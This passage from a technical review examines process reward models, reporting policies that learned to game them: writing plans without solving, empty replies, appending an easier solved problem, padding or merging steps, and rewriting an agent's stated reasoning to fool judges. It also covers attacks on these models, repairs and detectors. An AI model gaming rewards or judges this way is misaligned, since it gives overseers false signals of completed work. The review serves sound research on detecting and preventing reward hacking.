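and then adds up the results as usual. A small temperature T puts nearly all the weight on the lowest score.

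The next table shows a solution from one of their training runs. The first three steps of the solution only plan the work. The min-form column uses T = 1, which spreads the weight more evenly than the 0.1 they used in training. Both columns leave out the baseline that the algorithm normally subtracts.

| Step | PRM score | Sum-form credit | Min-form credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (plan) | 0.97 | 2.54 | −0.14 |
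| 2 (plan) | 0.75 | 1.57 | −0.19 |
| 3 (plan) | 0.99 | 0.82 | −0.23 |
| 4 | 0.90 | −0.17 | −0.27 |
| 5 (first error) | −0.53 | −1.07 | −0.32 |
| 6 | 0.70 | −0.54 | −0.21 |
| 7 | −0.70 | −1.24 | −0.25 |
| 8 | −0.22 | −0.54 | −0.08 |
| 9 | −0.32 | −0.32 | −0.05 |

Training makes steps with positive credit more likely and steps with negative credit less likely. The sum form therefore encourages the three planning steps and discourages everything after them. If the policy had stopped after planning, its total would have been 2.71 instead of 2.54. The min form discourages all nine steps, and the first error most.

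Policies trained with the sum form learned to write plans without solving the problem. When asked to evaluate a trigonometric expression, one policy wrote seven steps with headings about which identities to use and never put in a number.

| Reward for Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Credit | Course of training | Average on five benchmarks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | – | 39.5 |
| PRM only | Sum | Collapsed at step 25 | About 30 at step 80 |
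| PRM, plus checked answers on a tenth of the problems | Sum | Collapsed at step 25 | About 30 at step 80 |
| Checked answers only | – | Stable | 48.3 |
| PRM only | Min | Reward hacking at step 270 | 49.3 |
| PRM, plus checked answers on a tenth of the problems | Min | Stable | 53.3 |

The min form delayed reward hacking but didn't prevent it. In every run that used only the PRM, the policy eventually began giving empty replies or ones such as "Thank you". This PRM would have passed a closed-loop test that stopped at step 200.

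The scores for the trained models come from the best checkpoint of each run, except for the two collapsed runs. The 49.3% was therefore measured before the policy stopped solving problems. A developer who watched only the PRM's score would have had no reason to stop training at that point, because the score was still rising.

The mixed reward's lead over checked answers also depends heavily on one small benchmark, AMC23, which accounts for 4.5 of the 5.0 points. The mixed-reward model solved 33 of the 40 AMC23 problems, while the model trained on checked answers solved 24. For the two other policies that Cheng and colleagues trained, the lead was 3.8 and 2.7 points, with smaller gains on more of the benchmarks.

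The one-step solutions mentioned earlier came from the researchers' first baseline, which subtracted the average step reward of the competing answers once per step. If that average is 0.1, a ten-step solution loses 1.0, while the same solution written as one step loses 0.1. The policy reduced this penalty by leaving out the blank lines that mark the ends of steps. Subtracting a baseline for each token instead of each step removed the incentive.

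### How far a few checked answers can help

In the successful mixed run, about 800 problems had answer keys and 7,200 did not. To estimate how much protection the keys give, suppose the policy solves 70% of the problems and gets 1 point for each correct answer on a problem with a key. If it stops solving problems, it loses an average of 0.7 points on each problem with a key and nothing on the others, or 0.07 points per problem overall. An exploit that abandons the solution still increases total reward if it raises the process reward by more than 0.07 points per problem on average.

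By this estimate, checking a tenth of the answers deters only small exploits, and the run may have stayed stable partly because the policy hadn't produced a larger one. Before training, a tester can estimate how much extra reward an exploit would earn by comparing the score for a reply of "Thank you" with the scores for the policy's usual solutions.

Cheng and colleagues also tried a mixed reward with the process part doubled on the general model Qwen2.5-7B. Training collapsed at step 365. Four steps earlier, some solutions that the checker accepted had begun to repeat themselves until they hit the length limit. The checker evaluates only the final answer, so it gave these solutions full marks.

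The researchers blame the repetitive "correct" answers for the collapse. They gave such answers no reward, but this helped little, and the policy began repeating the same idea in different words, which their repetition detector missed. This fits their explanation, but repetition could also be an early symptom of a training failure with another cause. Restarting just before step 361 with a much lower length limit would help to distinguish between these explanations.

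### Appended problems and growing step counts

In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B against reward models that write their judgments in words. They built three of these reward models from the same 14-billion-parameter model and the same solutions: an outcome model, a PRM that judges each step and then the whole solution, and PRM-CoT, which also explains its reasoning before judging each step.

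In the first runs, the reward was the final verdict, 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect. The PRM and PRM-CoT gave nearly full reward within 50 to 100 training steps, while accuracy on MATH-500 fell almost to zero. The outcome model worked until about step 400, then failed suddenly.

The policy had learned to attempt the problem, then add a different, easier problem and solve it correctly. In a published sample, the question is how many minutes a walk takes, and the right answer is 204. The policy answers 2.5, then correctly multiplies a small matrix by −1/2, and receives a reward of 1.0.

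These runs come close to a fair comparison between PRMs and learned outcome models, since all three reward models share a base model, training solutions and policy. The PRMs failed much sooner. This may be because a model that has just approved each step of the appended problem is more likely to approve the whole answer. Dense rewards can't be the reason, because every run used a single verdict as the reward. Repeated runs would show how much of the difference in timing is due to chance.

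A simple program stopped the exploit by setting the reward to zero unless the response had exactly one answer section and one boxed result, with nothing after the answer.

With this rule in place, the researchers tried using the step verdicts as well. One version set the reward to

0.4 × k/n + 0.6 × y

where k of the n steps are correct according to the PRM and y is the final verdict. The policy began to divide its work into more and more steps. At training step 80 it solved a number-base problem in 19 steps, and at step 270 it took 39 to reach the same correct answer. The added steps mostly restate the notation or split up simple algebra.

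Even a small gain in reward from adding steps can become a large advantage under GRPO, which divides each reward's difference from the group's average by the spread of the group's rewards. If the PRM marks one step wrong, going from 19 steps to 39 raises the reward from 0.979 to 0.990. Suppose all 16 answers to a problem pass the final verdict, and half have 19 steps while the other half have 39. The longer answers get an advantage of +1 and the shorter ones −1, as if the longer ones had been right and the shorter ones wrong. On problems that the policy already solves, step count can become the main thing it learns.

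A different formula had the opposite effect. It gave each correct step in an n-step solution a reward of 1/n, so a step in a ten-step solution earned 0.1 and the only step of a one-step solution earned 1. The policy put its whole solution into one step, as happened under the faulty baseline in PURE.

Rahman and colleagues also tested a reward with no trained judge, which gave credit to answers that agreed with the majority of the 16 samples. The run trained on this reward tracked the run trained on checked answers for about 150 steps. Then the policy learned to give the same wrong answer every time.

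### More checking and fewer finished edits

The same divergence can appear outside mathematics when a general model judges the steps. Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026), in *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, trained an agent to edit film trailers. The policy, Qwen3.5-9B, inspects footage with software tools over many turns, then submits a result. The four tasks are selecting shots, ordering them, trimming them, and Fine Cut, the paper's name for finishing the sound and transitions.

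The outcome reward scored the submitted work. For the process reward, Gemini 3.8 Flash rated each turn three times, and the researchers compared the average with ratings for the same turn number in other attempts at the task. They multiplied the result by a weight of 0.5 and added it to the outcome reward. The weight stayed fixed for all 50 updates in one run and fell to zero between updates 20 and 30 in another.

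| Training reward | Score on all held-out tasks | Score on Fine Cut | Tool calls per attempt | Attempts cut off before finishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.284 | 0.152 | 61 | 1.5% |
| Outcome only | 0.413 | 0.201 | 52 | 0.3% |
| Outcome and process, fixed weight | 0.334 | 0.239 | 166 | 44.1% |
| Outcome and process, weight reduced to zero | 0.447 | 0.293 | 100 | 6.2% |

With the fixed weight, the process reward kept rising after update 30 while the outcome reward fell. The agent looked at more frames and reasoned at greater length, both sensible habits for an editor, but it often ran out of budget before submitting anything. It ended up worse at shot selection than the untrained model (0.482 against 0.657). The process term doesn't reward finishing, because it compares only turns that take place.

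Reducing the weight to zero kept much of the extra inspection and avoided most of the unfinished attempts. The researchers chose when to reduce it after seeing when the fixed-weight run went wrong, so a developer with other tasks would need a closed-loop test to choose the timing.

Nearly 90% of the gain over the outcome-only run comes from Fine Cut, the longest task. The researchers suggest that long attempts mix more good turns with bad ones, so a single outcome score gives more turns misleading credit. Their judge rated 17% of the untrained model's turns on Fine Cut as good and 36% as bad, compared with 55% and 9% on shot selection.

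Fine Cut is also the only task whose outcome score comes entirely from a model judge, and the same judge scored the edits in training and in the final evaluation. Some of the gain may therefore come from the policy learning what this judge scores highly. Ratings from human editors would show how much of it does. The researchers evaluated each trained model four times, which reduces noise but doesn't show how much results would vary between training runs.

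### Where the fault lay

The exploits in the four studies look varied, but in most of them the step judgments were defensible.

| What the policy learned to do | Study | Why it earned reward | Did the judge misjudge the text? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write one empty sentence, or nothing | *Reward Under Attack* (Qwen); Cheng and colleagues | No step contained an error | No |
| Plan without calculating | Cheng and colleagues | The sum kept the high planning scores and avoided low ones | No |
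| Put the whole solution in one step | Cheng and colleagues; Rahman and colleagues | The formula penalised extra steps | Not mainly |
| Double the number of steps | Rahman and colleagues | A larger share of the steps was correct | Not mainly |
| Keep inspecting until the budget ran out | Zhao and colleagues | Single turns looked useful | Not clear |
| Append an easier problem | Rahman and colleagues | The verdict reflected the wrong problem | Yes |
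| Write wrong solutions that the PRM favoured | *Reward Under Attack* (Skywork) | The PRM overrated them | Yes |

A PRM with a perfect ProcessBench score could still reward an empty sentence, because ProcessBench doesn't test whether a solution is finished. Better error detection would help with the last two rows of the table but do little for the first three, which need a change to the reward formula or a separate check that the policy has answered the question.

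Most of the known exploits can be reproduced with simple, fixed edits. Before any training, a tester can take a set of real solutions and cut each one after its first sentence, keep only the plan, merge all the steps, split every step in two, or append a solved easy problem. Scoring the results with the exact training formula takes minutes. These checks can't replace the closed-loop test, since the next policy may learn an exploit that isn't on the list.

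### When process rewards helped

Three of the four studies also include runs in which a process reward beat the alternative. PURE's mixed reward beat it for all three policies, and the PURE runs that used a PRM reached the same MATH-500 accuracy as runs rewarded on checked answers in about 30% as many training steps. The video-editing agent did best when the process reward was gradually phased out.

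In the most surprising case, Rahman and colleagues used PRM-CoT's final verdict as the reward, with the format rule in place, and raised average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks from 34.5% to 47.4%. Training on checked answers reached 43.9%. PRM-CoT's lead on some benchmarks is a single problem, but it held when the researchers averaged over 16 answers per problem. On AIME 2025, for instance, PRM-CoT averaged 22.7% and training on checked answers averaged 15.8%. A copy trained on random rewards didn't improve.

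Training against a PRM can improve a policy more than training against known correct answers, even though the PRM makes mistakes. One likely reason is that the PRM's training labels came from a 32-billion-parameter model, larger than the policy, so the policy could learn indirectly from that model. A PRM can also reject solutions that reach the right answer by bad reasoning.

This result supports using a PRM to judge whole solutions more than it supports dense rewards. A version that used the step verdicts to assign credit to individual steps reached 44.0% on three benchmarks, compared with 41.1% for the final verdict alone, but without a penalty on the number of steps, its solutions kept getting longer. The plain PRM, which doesn't explain its verdicts, is harder to assess because it matched checked answers in the six-benchmark results but fell 4 points behind in the averages reported from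 the training curves.

The successful set-ups shared three features. The policies could already solve a fair share of the tasks. The reward didn't grow just because a solution had more steps. Information from outside the PRM (checked answers, an outcome score or a format rule) limited the damage. Even PURE's PRM-only run fits this description, because the researchers used true accuracy to pick a checkpoint from before the collapse.

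Comparisons within the studies support the second and third features. Switching from the sum to the min form, adding the format rule, and reducing the process weight each improved a failing run while most other settings stayed the same. No study tested the first feature by training policies of very different starting ability against the same PRM on the same problems.

These measures delay or limit reward hacking in particular runs but don't make the PRM harder to fool. For this reason, Jia and colleagues (2026) still list training with PRMs as an open problem. They suggest updating the PRM as the policy changes. This would be easier with their own PRM because it learns from final answers alone.

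## Repairing a reward model and testing it again

A tester who finds exploits can give them to the developer, who retrains the PRM to score them lower. Rescoring the same edits afterwards is a weak check, because the PRM may have learned to recognise only those edits. A developer can also remove exploits by making the PRM useless. A model that gave every solution a score of 0.5 would have no exploits, since no edit could raise a solution's score.

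### A fair before-and-after comparison

Shihab and Afrin describe a protocol for testing a repair. In outline, the developer should:

1. Split the problems into one set for finding exploits, one for choosing training settings and one for the final test.
2. Fix the main measures, the exploit threshold and the number of edits per problem before seeing any results.
3. Attack the original PRM on the final test problems.
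4. Retrain the PRM on exploits from the first set only.
5. Attack the retrained PRM on the final test problems, using a new search with the same number of edits.
6. Include wordings, and at least one whole type of edit, that the PRM did not see in training.
7. Compare how well the two PRMs handle ordinary solutions.

The second attack has to be a new search because retraining may close one weakness and open another.

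Measuring ordinary performance requires at least two metrics. AUROC is the chance that a random correct solution scores higher than a random wrong one. The Brier score is the average squared difference between a solution's score and its label, which is 1 for correct and 0 for wrong, so a lower Brier score is better. Halving every score would leave AUROC unchanged but usually change the Brier score. It would also halve the gain from every exploit, so a smaller gain is little evidence that the repair worked unless the usual gap between the scores of correct and wrong solutions has stayed about the same.

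### From 44 exploits to one

Shihab and Afrin first repaired Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B with LoRA, a method that freezes a model's weights and trains a small number of added ones. Sixty training steps lowered the scores of the exploits their search had found. A new search found one exploit, down from 44 in the original search, and the largest gain fell from 0.294 to 0.0012. The repaired model still ranked the correct solution first in all 58 ordinary pairs they checked.

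This comparison overstates the repair's effect because the two searches weren't matched. The 44 exploits came from a search of all 107 problems, and Shihab and Afrin did not run an attack on the original PRM that matched the later search. The 44 exploits were also individual edits, spread over only 18 problems. In a stricter run, the researchers trained on 13 exploits from half of the problems and attacked the other half. They again found one exploit, with a gain of 0.0092, but this run also lacked a matched baseline.

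On MATH-500, the number of exploits fell from 41 to 0. The most successful edit in the new search left a wrong solution's score just 0.0003 below the correct solution's. That doesn't count as an exploit, but a slightly better edit might have succeeded.

### The paired result

For the paired test, Shihab and Afrin used 53 problems for the repair and 54 for evaluation. They chose their main measures in advance, though without registering them publicly. The search of the first set produced 20 exploits, all of them using verification padding. Training then minimised

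L_clean + (λ/n) Σ max(0, S(edited) − S(original) + m)

where the sum runs over n exploits, m is 0.10 and λ is 0.5. If a correct solution scores 0.85 and its padded wrong version scores 0.87, that pair contributes 0.12 to the sum. It stops contributing once the wrong version scores at least 0.10 below the correct one. L_clean is meant to keep the scores of ordinary solutions near their original values.

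The researchers repeated the training three times and attacked each PRM twice. A problem counts as exploited if either attack succeeded.

| Measure on the 54 evaluation problems | Original PRM | Repaired PRMs |
|---|---|---|
| Problems with an exploit | 8 | 2, 3 and 4 |
| Average best gain per problem | 0.021 | 0.006 to 0.009 |
| 95th percentile of best gains | 0.146 | At most 0.034 |
| Largest gain | 0.333 | 0.177 to 0.212 |
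| AUROC (higher is better) | 0.884 | 0.915 to 0.935 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.342 | 0.365 to 0.385 |

The repair clearly helped on problems left out of its training. The 95% interval for the fall in average gain excluded zero in all three runs. But the repair removed only between half and three quarters of the exploited problems, while it appears from the unpaired figures to have removed nearly all of them. The worst remaining attack kept more than half of its original gain. The two results may differ partly because the first repair was trained with a simpler loss.

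The 54 problems appear to be half of the 107 that Shihab and Afrin had already searched, yet the new attack on the unrepaired PRM found a gain of 0.333, above the earlier maximum of 0.294. Since a second search of the same model found a larger gain than the first, a single search after a repair can also miss the worst exploit.

### Better ranking, worse calibration

AUROC improved but the Brier score got worse because the repair raised the scores of both correct and wrong solutions. The training loss allows this. L_clean is meant to limit changes to ordinary scores, but the other term depends only on the difference between two scores, so training can reduce it either by raising the correct solution's score or by lowering the wrong one's.

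Even the original Brier score of 0.342 was worse than the 0.25 that a constant score of 0.5 would get. The researchers averaged the step scores, which was never a good way to estimate the chance that the final answer is right, because a wrong solution with one bad step out of five can have a high average. The further rise in the Brier score matters to a developer who accepts every solution above a fixed score, because more wrong solutions will now pass. Choosing a new threshold on separate problems would deal with this without changing the ranking.

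Higher scores for correct solutions could also make the repair look better than it is. If a correct solution rises from 0.80 to 0.95, a padded wrong version that still scores 0.90 no longer counts as an exploit, even though it would beat another correct solution scored at 0.85. The average gap between correct solutions and ordinary wrong ones stayed at about 0.2, so the repair did not just move the scores closer together. Publishing the padded wrong solutions' scores before and after the repair would show how far they fell.

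The researchers also checked whether the PRM ranked a correct solution above three corrupted versions. It did so for every problem, before and after the repair. The corrupted versions used a confident conclusion, a nearby wrong number and an authoritative wrapper, but not verification padding, the edit that had produced all 20 training exploits. The test therefore found no obvious harm from the repair but could not detect an improvement.

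### The choice of attacks made little difference

Shihab and Afrin had found their training exploits with MAP-Elites, the search that keeps the best edit in each cell of a grid. They repeated the repair with exploits found by random search, exhaustive search and a search for the largest gains only. Each of these sets contained 13 exploits, compared with 20 from MAP-Elites. Training on each set left 2 of the 54 problems exploitable in both runs, which is at least as good as the MAP-Elites result. Shihab and Afrin conclude that the repair comes from training on exploits, regardless of which search finds them.

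A further control used L_clean alone, and no measure changed. This was probably inevitable, because if L_clean penalises movement away from the PRM's original scores, it starts at zero and training has nothing to reduce. The control therefore can't rule out that other fine-tuning would work as well as training on exploits. A more informative control would use the same loss on correct solutions paired with ordinary wrong ones, without padding.

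The experiment also provides little evidence about new kinds of attack. The researchers tried to keep one type of edit out of training, but all of the training exploits were of that type, so none were left to train on. They also tested new wordings of the same edits, but these exploited the model on only 2 of the 54 problems before the repair and on none or one after it.

They could not repair the RLHFlow PRM because their code for reading its scores doesn't pass gradients back to the model. The score is an ordinary ratio of two word probabilities, so the limit seems to be in the code rather than the PRM.

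Developers should compare any repair with changing how step scores are aggregated. Taking the minimum of Qwen's step scores had already removed nearly all the GSM8K exploits without training. The paper doesn't report a paired test of that alternative. It also doesn't give ProcessBench or PRMBench scores for the repaired model.

### Training against an opponent that keeps learning

A one-off repair covers only the exploits that the tester has already found. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* proposes APRM, which trains the PRM alongside a generator that keeps looking for new errors. The generator takes a correct step from a worked solution and rewrites it. An automatic checker, called an oracle, labels the new step right or wrong, and the PRM has to judge the step without seeing that label.

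| The rewritten step is | The PRM calls it | Generator's reward | PRM's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Correct | +1 | −1 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | +1 |
| Correct | Correct | −1 | +1 |
| Correct | Wrong | −1 | −1 |

The generator gets the most reward when it writes an error that the PRM misses. A penalty for correct steps stops it from leaving the text unchanged. Both models start from Llama-3.1-8B, and training alternates between them every five updates. Half of the PRM's examples are correct steps from the MATH training set, and the other half are errors from current and earlier versions of the generator. The errors from earlier versions help the PRM keep detecting older kinds of errors.

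The paper illustrates the generator's progress with a die whose faces change after the first roll. There is a 1/3 chance of getting a die that shows a 2 with probability 2/6, and a 2/3 chance of getting one that shows a 2 with probability 1/6, so the overall probability of a 2 is 2/9. Early in training, the generator miscounts the odd faces. Later, it takes the unweighted average of 2/6 and 1/6 and gets 1/4, an error that is harder to spot because each smaller calculation is correct.

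The paper also argues that training converges to a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing its strategy alone. The argument relies on penalty terms that make each player's objective strongly concave in its own strategy, but this doesn't guarantee convergence when the players' rewards don't cancel out. Suppose one player picks x and earns xy − 0.005x², while the other picks y and earns xy − 0.005y². Each objective is strongly concave in the player's own number, and the only equilibrium is x = y = 0. But from x = y = 1, both players gain by increasing their numbers, so they move away from the equilibrium.

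The paper says in a footnote that it doesn't claim to find the equilibrium in practice. Even at an equilibrium, the PRM would be optimal only against this generator, so a different attacker might still fool it.

### How the oracle can mislabel a step

The PRM can only learn what the oracle labels correctly. The oracle compares each rewritten step with the original in two stages. It first checks that the rewrite is similar but not identical, using limits on length, edit distance and similarity of meaning. It then checks for signs of an error, such as a different algebraic result, a division by zero, inconsistent units or a theorem whose conditions don't hold.

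A rewritten step can give a different equation from the original and still be correct. Suppose the problem gives x + y = 10 and x − y = 2, and the original step adds the equations to get 2x = 12. A rewrite that subtracts them to get 2y = 8 is also correct, but the two results are not equivalent, so comparing the rewrite with the original would wrongly flag an error. If the oracle labels such steps wrong, training on those labels teaches the PRM to reject valid alternatives.

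The similarity limits cause other problems. The oracle rejects a rewrite if its sentence embedding, a vector that represents its meaning, has a similarity above 0.9 to that of the original step. A long step with one wrong digit could easily exceed that, so the filter may remove some of the subtlest errors. The showcased die error seems to break another limit, a maximum edit distance of 0.35. The rewrite is nearly 80% longer than the original step, so the added length alone would bring the distance to about 0.44 if it is measured as a share of the longer text.

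It is also unclear how the oracle combines its checks. If a step had to fail all of them to count as wrong, it would need a unit error, an illegal operation and a misused theorem at the same time. If failing one were enough, many correct paraphrases would count as wrong, because they share between 50% and 95% of their names, numbers and operators with the original, and one of the structural checks flags any rewrite in that range.

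The trained PRM still misses some theorem errors. In one published example, it accepts a solution that applies the alternating series test to a series whose signs don't alternate with every term. The paper suggests that the generator struggles to write such errors. The oracle may also fail to recognise them, since checking a theorem's conditions automatically is hard. The paper reports no comparison between the oracle's labels and human ones. Checking a few hundred steps by hand would be a sensible minimum before anyone reuses the method.

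### The reported 3.4-point gain

The researchers tested the trained PRM by using it to guide four language models through five mathematics benchmarks, with up to five samples for each step. They report an average gain of 3.4 points over ReST-MCTS, a PRM whose training data comes from tree search. In the November 2025 preprint, the printed averages don't match the benchmark scores in the same rows. The table compares the printed averages with averages recalculated from those scores.

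| Model that solves the problems | ReST-MCTS: printed, recalculated | APRM: printed, recalculated | APRM's lead: printed, recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81.7, 80.7 | 83.0, 83.3 | 1.3, 2.6 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 82.3, 80.3 | 85.0, 83.2 | 2.7, 2.9 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 72.6, 79.9 | 85.2, 81.8 | 12.6, 1.9 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 56.9, 51.0 | 58.6, 52.9 | 1.7, 1.8 |
| Average lead | | | 4.6, 2.3 |

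The rows support a gain of about 2.3 points, and neither set of averages gives 3.4. No weighting of the benchmarks could produce the 12.6-point lead for Gemma-3-27B, because APRM's largest lead on any single benchmark for that model is 6.4 points.

The error affects one of the paper's main conclusions, that ordinary PRMs stop helping stronger models while APRM continues to help. ReST-MCTS scores 7.6 points lower than tree-of-thoughts prompting on Gemma-3-27B according to the printed averages, but about 2 points higher when the averages are recalculated.

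The science results also need checking. With Gemma-3-12B, APRM scores 3% to 4% higher than ReST-MCTS, in relative terms, in all ten subjects. Separate test runs would normally vary more than that. Tree-of-thoughts prompting also beat APRM on this test, by 47.6% to 43.2%.

The ICML 2026 summary of *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* says the method improves accuracy but gives no figures. Anyone citing the 3.4 points should check them against the tables in the conference version.

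### Does higher accuracy show robustness?

A gain of 2 or 3 points would be useful, but it would mainly show that the PRM is better at spotting natural errors. It would not be evidence that the PRM resists attack, because the solutions were not designed to fool it, and choosing among five samples per step gives few chances to find a bad step that it scores highly.

In a second experiment, which more closely resembles an attack, the researchers trained Gemma-3-12B with reinforcement learning. They used the sum of the PRM's step scores together with a reward for the correct final answer.

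| Reward used in training | MATH-500 (%) | JEEBench (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 76.8 | 43.2 |
| Final answer only | 80.0 | 48.2 |
| ReST-MCTS PRM | 83.0 | 51.6 |
| APRM | 86.8 | 58.6 |

The APRM run avoided the collapse that Cheng and colleagues saw when they summed step rewards, since a policy that had stopped solving problems could not have reached these scores. The final-answer reward may have prevented the collapse. The paper doesn't show how PRM scores or solution lengths changed during training, and a policy can inflate its PRM scores for some time before its accuracy falls.

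The game also leaves out most of the exploits that policies and testers have found. The generator only replaces one correct step with a wrong one, so it never adds restatements, splits steps, stops after the plan or solves an easier problem. Even a PRM that judged every step perfectly would give high scores to true but useless steps, so padding would still raise the mean score. To test robustness directly, the researchers could freeze the finished PRM, train a new generator against it, and run padding and reordering tests on the original and retrained models.

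### Adversarial training for outcome models

Bukharin and colleagues had already tried adversarial training on outcome reward models in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025). Their method, Adv-RM, uses reinforcement learning to train a policy to write poor responses that earn high rewards and differ from the reward model's training data. They then add these responses to that data and retrain the reward model. They report that the attacks exposed failures in large models, including a 340-billion-parameter Nemotron reward model, and that retraining made later reinforcement learning more stable.

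General chat responses can't be checked against a reference answer, so Adv-RM searches for responses that reward models disagree on. If one model rates a response highly and another rates it poorly, at least one of them is wrong. But models trained on similar data can make the same mistakes, and the method will miss an exploit that both rate highly.

The APRM researchers adapted Adv-RM to PRMs, using two trained with different random seeds. With GPT-OSS-120B, this version averaged 76.1% on the five benchmarks, compared with 83.3% for APRM. The comparison is only weak evidence against Bukharin and colleagues' own results, because the adaptation used different training data and a different kind of reward model.

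In *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) use the reward model to guide a search for inputs it currently gets wrong. They report that this can expose and fix blind spots without large-scale relabelling. The paraphrase training that Wu and colleagues used with reWordBench does not include such a search.

### Three detectors that need the original

A developer who can't retrain a PRM could try to detect inflated scores instead. In EST-PRM, Shihab and colleagues tested three detectors on Math-Shepherd. Below, S is the PRM's score, x is the original trace and x′ is the edited one.

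| Detector | Flags x′ when | Added steps: caught, false alarms | Reordering: caught, false alarms | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critic ensemble | min(S(x′), critic's score for x′) > 1.1 × S(x) | 19%, 5% | 34%, 6% | 0.72 |
| Length penalty | S(x′) − 0.02 × steps in x′ > 1.1 × (S(x) − 0.02 × steps in x) | 13%, 4% | 22%, 5% | 0.63 |
| Conformal abstention | S(x′) is below the lowest 5% of scores for honest traces | 0%, 1% | 0%, 1% | 0.53 |

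An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, so even the best detector is weak. If one trace in a hundred had added steps, the critic ensemble would catch a fifth of those traces, and only about 4% of the traces it flagged would have added steps.

Conformal abstention uses a set of trusted examples to decide which scores are unusual. Here the trusted set was 1,000 honest traces, and the rule abstained when a new score was unusually low. Score inflation raises a trace's score, which makes the rule less likely to flag it. For example, if the cut-off is 0.30 and padding raises a wrong trace's score from 0.40 to 0.70, the trace moves further from being flagged.

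Shihab and colleagues instead attribute the failure to edits that move scores around within the honest range without pushing them beyond its upper tail. That may be true, but their published rule never checks for unusually high scores. Reversing the rule would probably not help much, because many correct solutions also score near the maximum, so a score of 0.85 could come from either a correct solution or padding.

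The other two rules also defeat their own purpose. When the critic finds an error and outputs 0, the minimum is 0 and the ensemble raises no flag. It therefore misses inflated solutions that the critic has marked as wrong, which are the ones a developer most needs to catch. Under this formula, an unedited trace could also never cause a false alarm, because the minimum can't exceed the trace's own score. The reported false alarm rates of 5% and 6% suggest that the experiment used a different rule or comparison.

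The length penalty makes padding harder to flag. Suppose four added steps raise a five-step trace's score from 0.70 to 0.80. That rise exceeds 10%, but the penalty lowers the two scores to 0.60 and 0.62, so the detector does not flag the padding. Both formulas make more sense as replacements for the PRM's score. Ranking solutions by the penalised score would cut the benefit of this padding from 0.10 to 0.02, though it would also subtract 0.40 from every legitimate 20-step solution. Ranking by the minimum of the PRM's and critic's scores would put any solution that the critic rejects at the bottom.

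The critic ensemble and the length penalty can't run in deployment as described, because both compare the edited trace with the original, and when a policy writes a padded solution, no unpadded version exists. Conformal abstention doesn't need the original, but it caught nothing.

A deployable detector would have to build its own comparison. For example, a program could delete steps that only repeat earlier ones, score the shortened solution and flag the original if the score drops sharply. In the invented baker example, deleting the seven restatements would lower the wrong trace's mean score from 0.86 to 0.57. A policy could learn to write padding that the program doesn't recognise, so the developer would need to attack the PRM and the program together.

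## Testing step-level judges of software agents

A software agent is a language model that acts through tools. It searches a calendar or clicks a button, reads the result and chooses its next action. Its trace therefore mixes the agent's own text with results from outside it. Developers now use process rewards for software agents too. *Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents* (2026) uses them to train a model to operate desktop programs, and *Adaptive Milestone Reward for GUI Agents* (2026) identifies reward hacking as a main obstacle to using them for agents on phones.

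The attacks on PRMs in EST-PRM, *Reward Under Attack* and Shihab and Afrin's search all use mathematics problems, so they give no direct evidence about PRMs for agents, code, medicine or images. Benchmarks for agent PRMs mostly test error detection. *ToolPRMBench* (2026) gives the PRM a correct and an incorrect tool call at the same point in a task and checks whether it can tell them apart. *AgentRobustBench* (2026) perturbs the tools and requests that the agent sees, so it tests the agent rather than its judge.

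### What changes when steps are actions

In a mathematical trace, a tester can delete a step and leave the rest of the text alone. In an agent's trace, if the tester deletes the call that created a file, every later result that shows the file becomes impossible. A judge may be right to lower its score for such a trace. Some agent actions, such as sending an email, also can't be undone.

Agents can often complete a task in several ways, so a difference from the reference solution is not always an error. *EnvFactory* (2026), which trains tool-using agents, notes that independent read-only calls can run in different orders and that settings such as the number of search results can vary.

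A step can also be harmless without being useful. In *AgentProcessBench*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) had people label 8,509 agent steps as +1 (correct and useful), 0 (neutral or exploratory) or −1 (wrong or harmful). A redundant restatement gets 0. After an error, every step that depends on it gets −1 until the agent corrects the error or moves to an unrelated subtask.

With these labels, padding changes the mean score even if the judge is perfect. Adding five neutral steps to five wrong ones raises the mean from −1 to −0.5, and adding them to five correct ones lowers it from 1 to 0.5. A tester should first check whether the original steps kept their scores and whether the added steps scored near 0. If both are true, the problem is in the averaging.

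An attacker can also mislead a judge through the agent's stated reasoning. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) found that rewriting a web agent's reasoning, with its actions and screenshots unchanged, led model judges to accept many more failed attempts.

### How far people agree

A robustness test needs labels that people can agree on. Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, measured this agreement on web tasks. Their verifier, a pipeline built on a language model, writes a list of criteria for the task, finds the relevant screenshots, and then judges whether the user got what they asked for (the outcome verdict) and how well the agent worked (the process score). An agent that did everything right until a login page blocked it gets full process credit but a failed outcome.

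The table shows agreement on 106 traces as Cohen's κ, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

| Who is compared | Outcome | Process |
|---|---|---|
| Two people | 0.57 | 0.45 for yes-or-no verdicts, 0.36 for scores cut at 0.8 |
| Verifier and people | 0.58 | 0.43 |

Annotators agreed with each other less about process than about outcome, and the verifier also agreed with them less about process. Rosset and colleagues conclude that their verifier agrees with people about as well as people agree with each other, but their comparison favours the verifier. They compared it with labels that combined several people's judgments, which are usually less noisy than one person's. The annotators also scored the process against criteria that the verifier had written.

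In a second stage, the annotators saw the verifier's reasoning and could change their verdicts. Rosset and colleagues say that agreement on outcomes improved slightly, but κ fell from 0.57 to 0.53. κ could fall even though the number of disagreements dropped from 22 to 18, because it corrects for chance agreement. Nearly all the changed verdicts went from success to failure, and two people agree more often by chance when most verdicts are "failure". The published figures imply that chance agreement rose from about 52% to 64%.

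Fan and colleagues' annotators reached a κ of 0.77 on single steps, so low agreement on process isn't inevitable. But after finding in pilot studies that steps in complex tasks were ambiguous, the researchers gave the annotators official solutions and labels from three language models. The final labels matched each model's only 67% to 72% of the time, so the annotators didn't simply copy the models. Still, the result doesn't show how well people would agree without this help.

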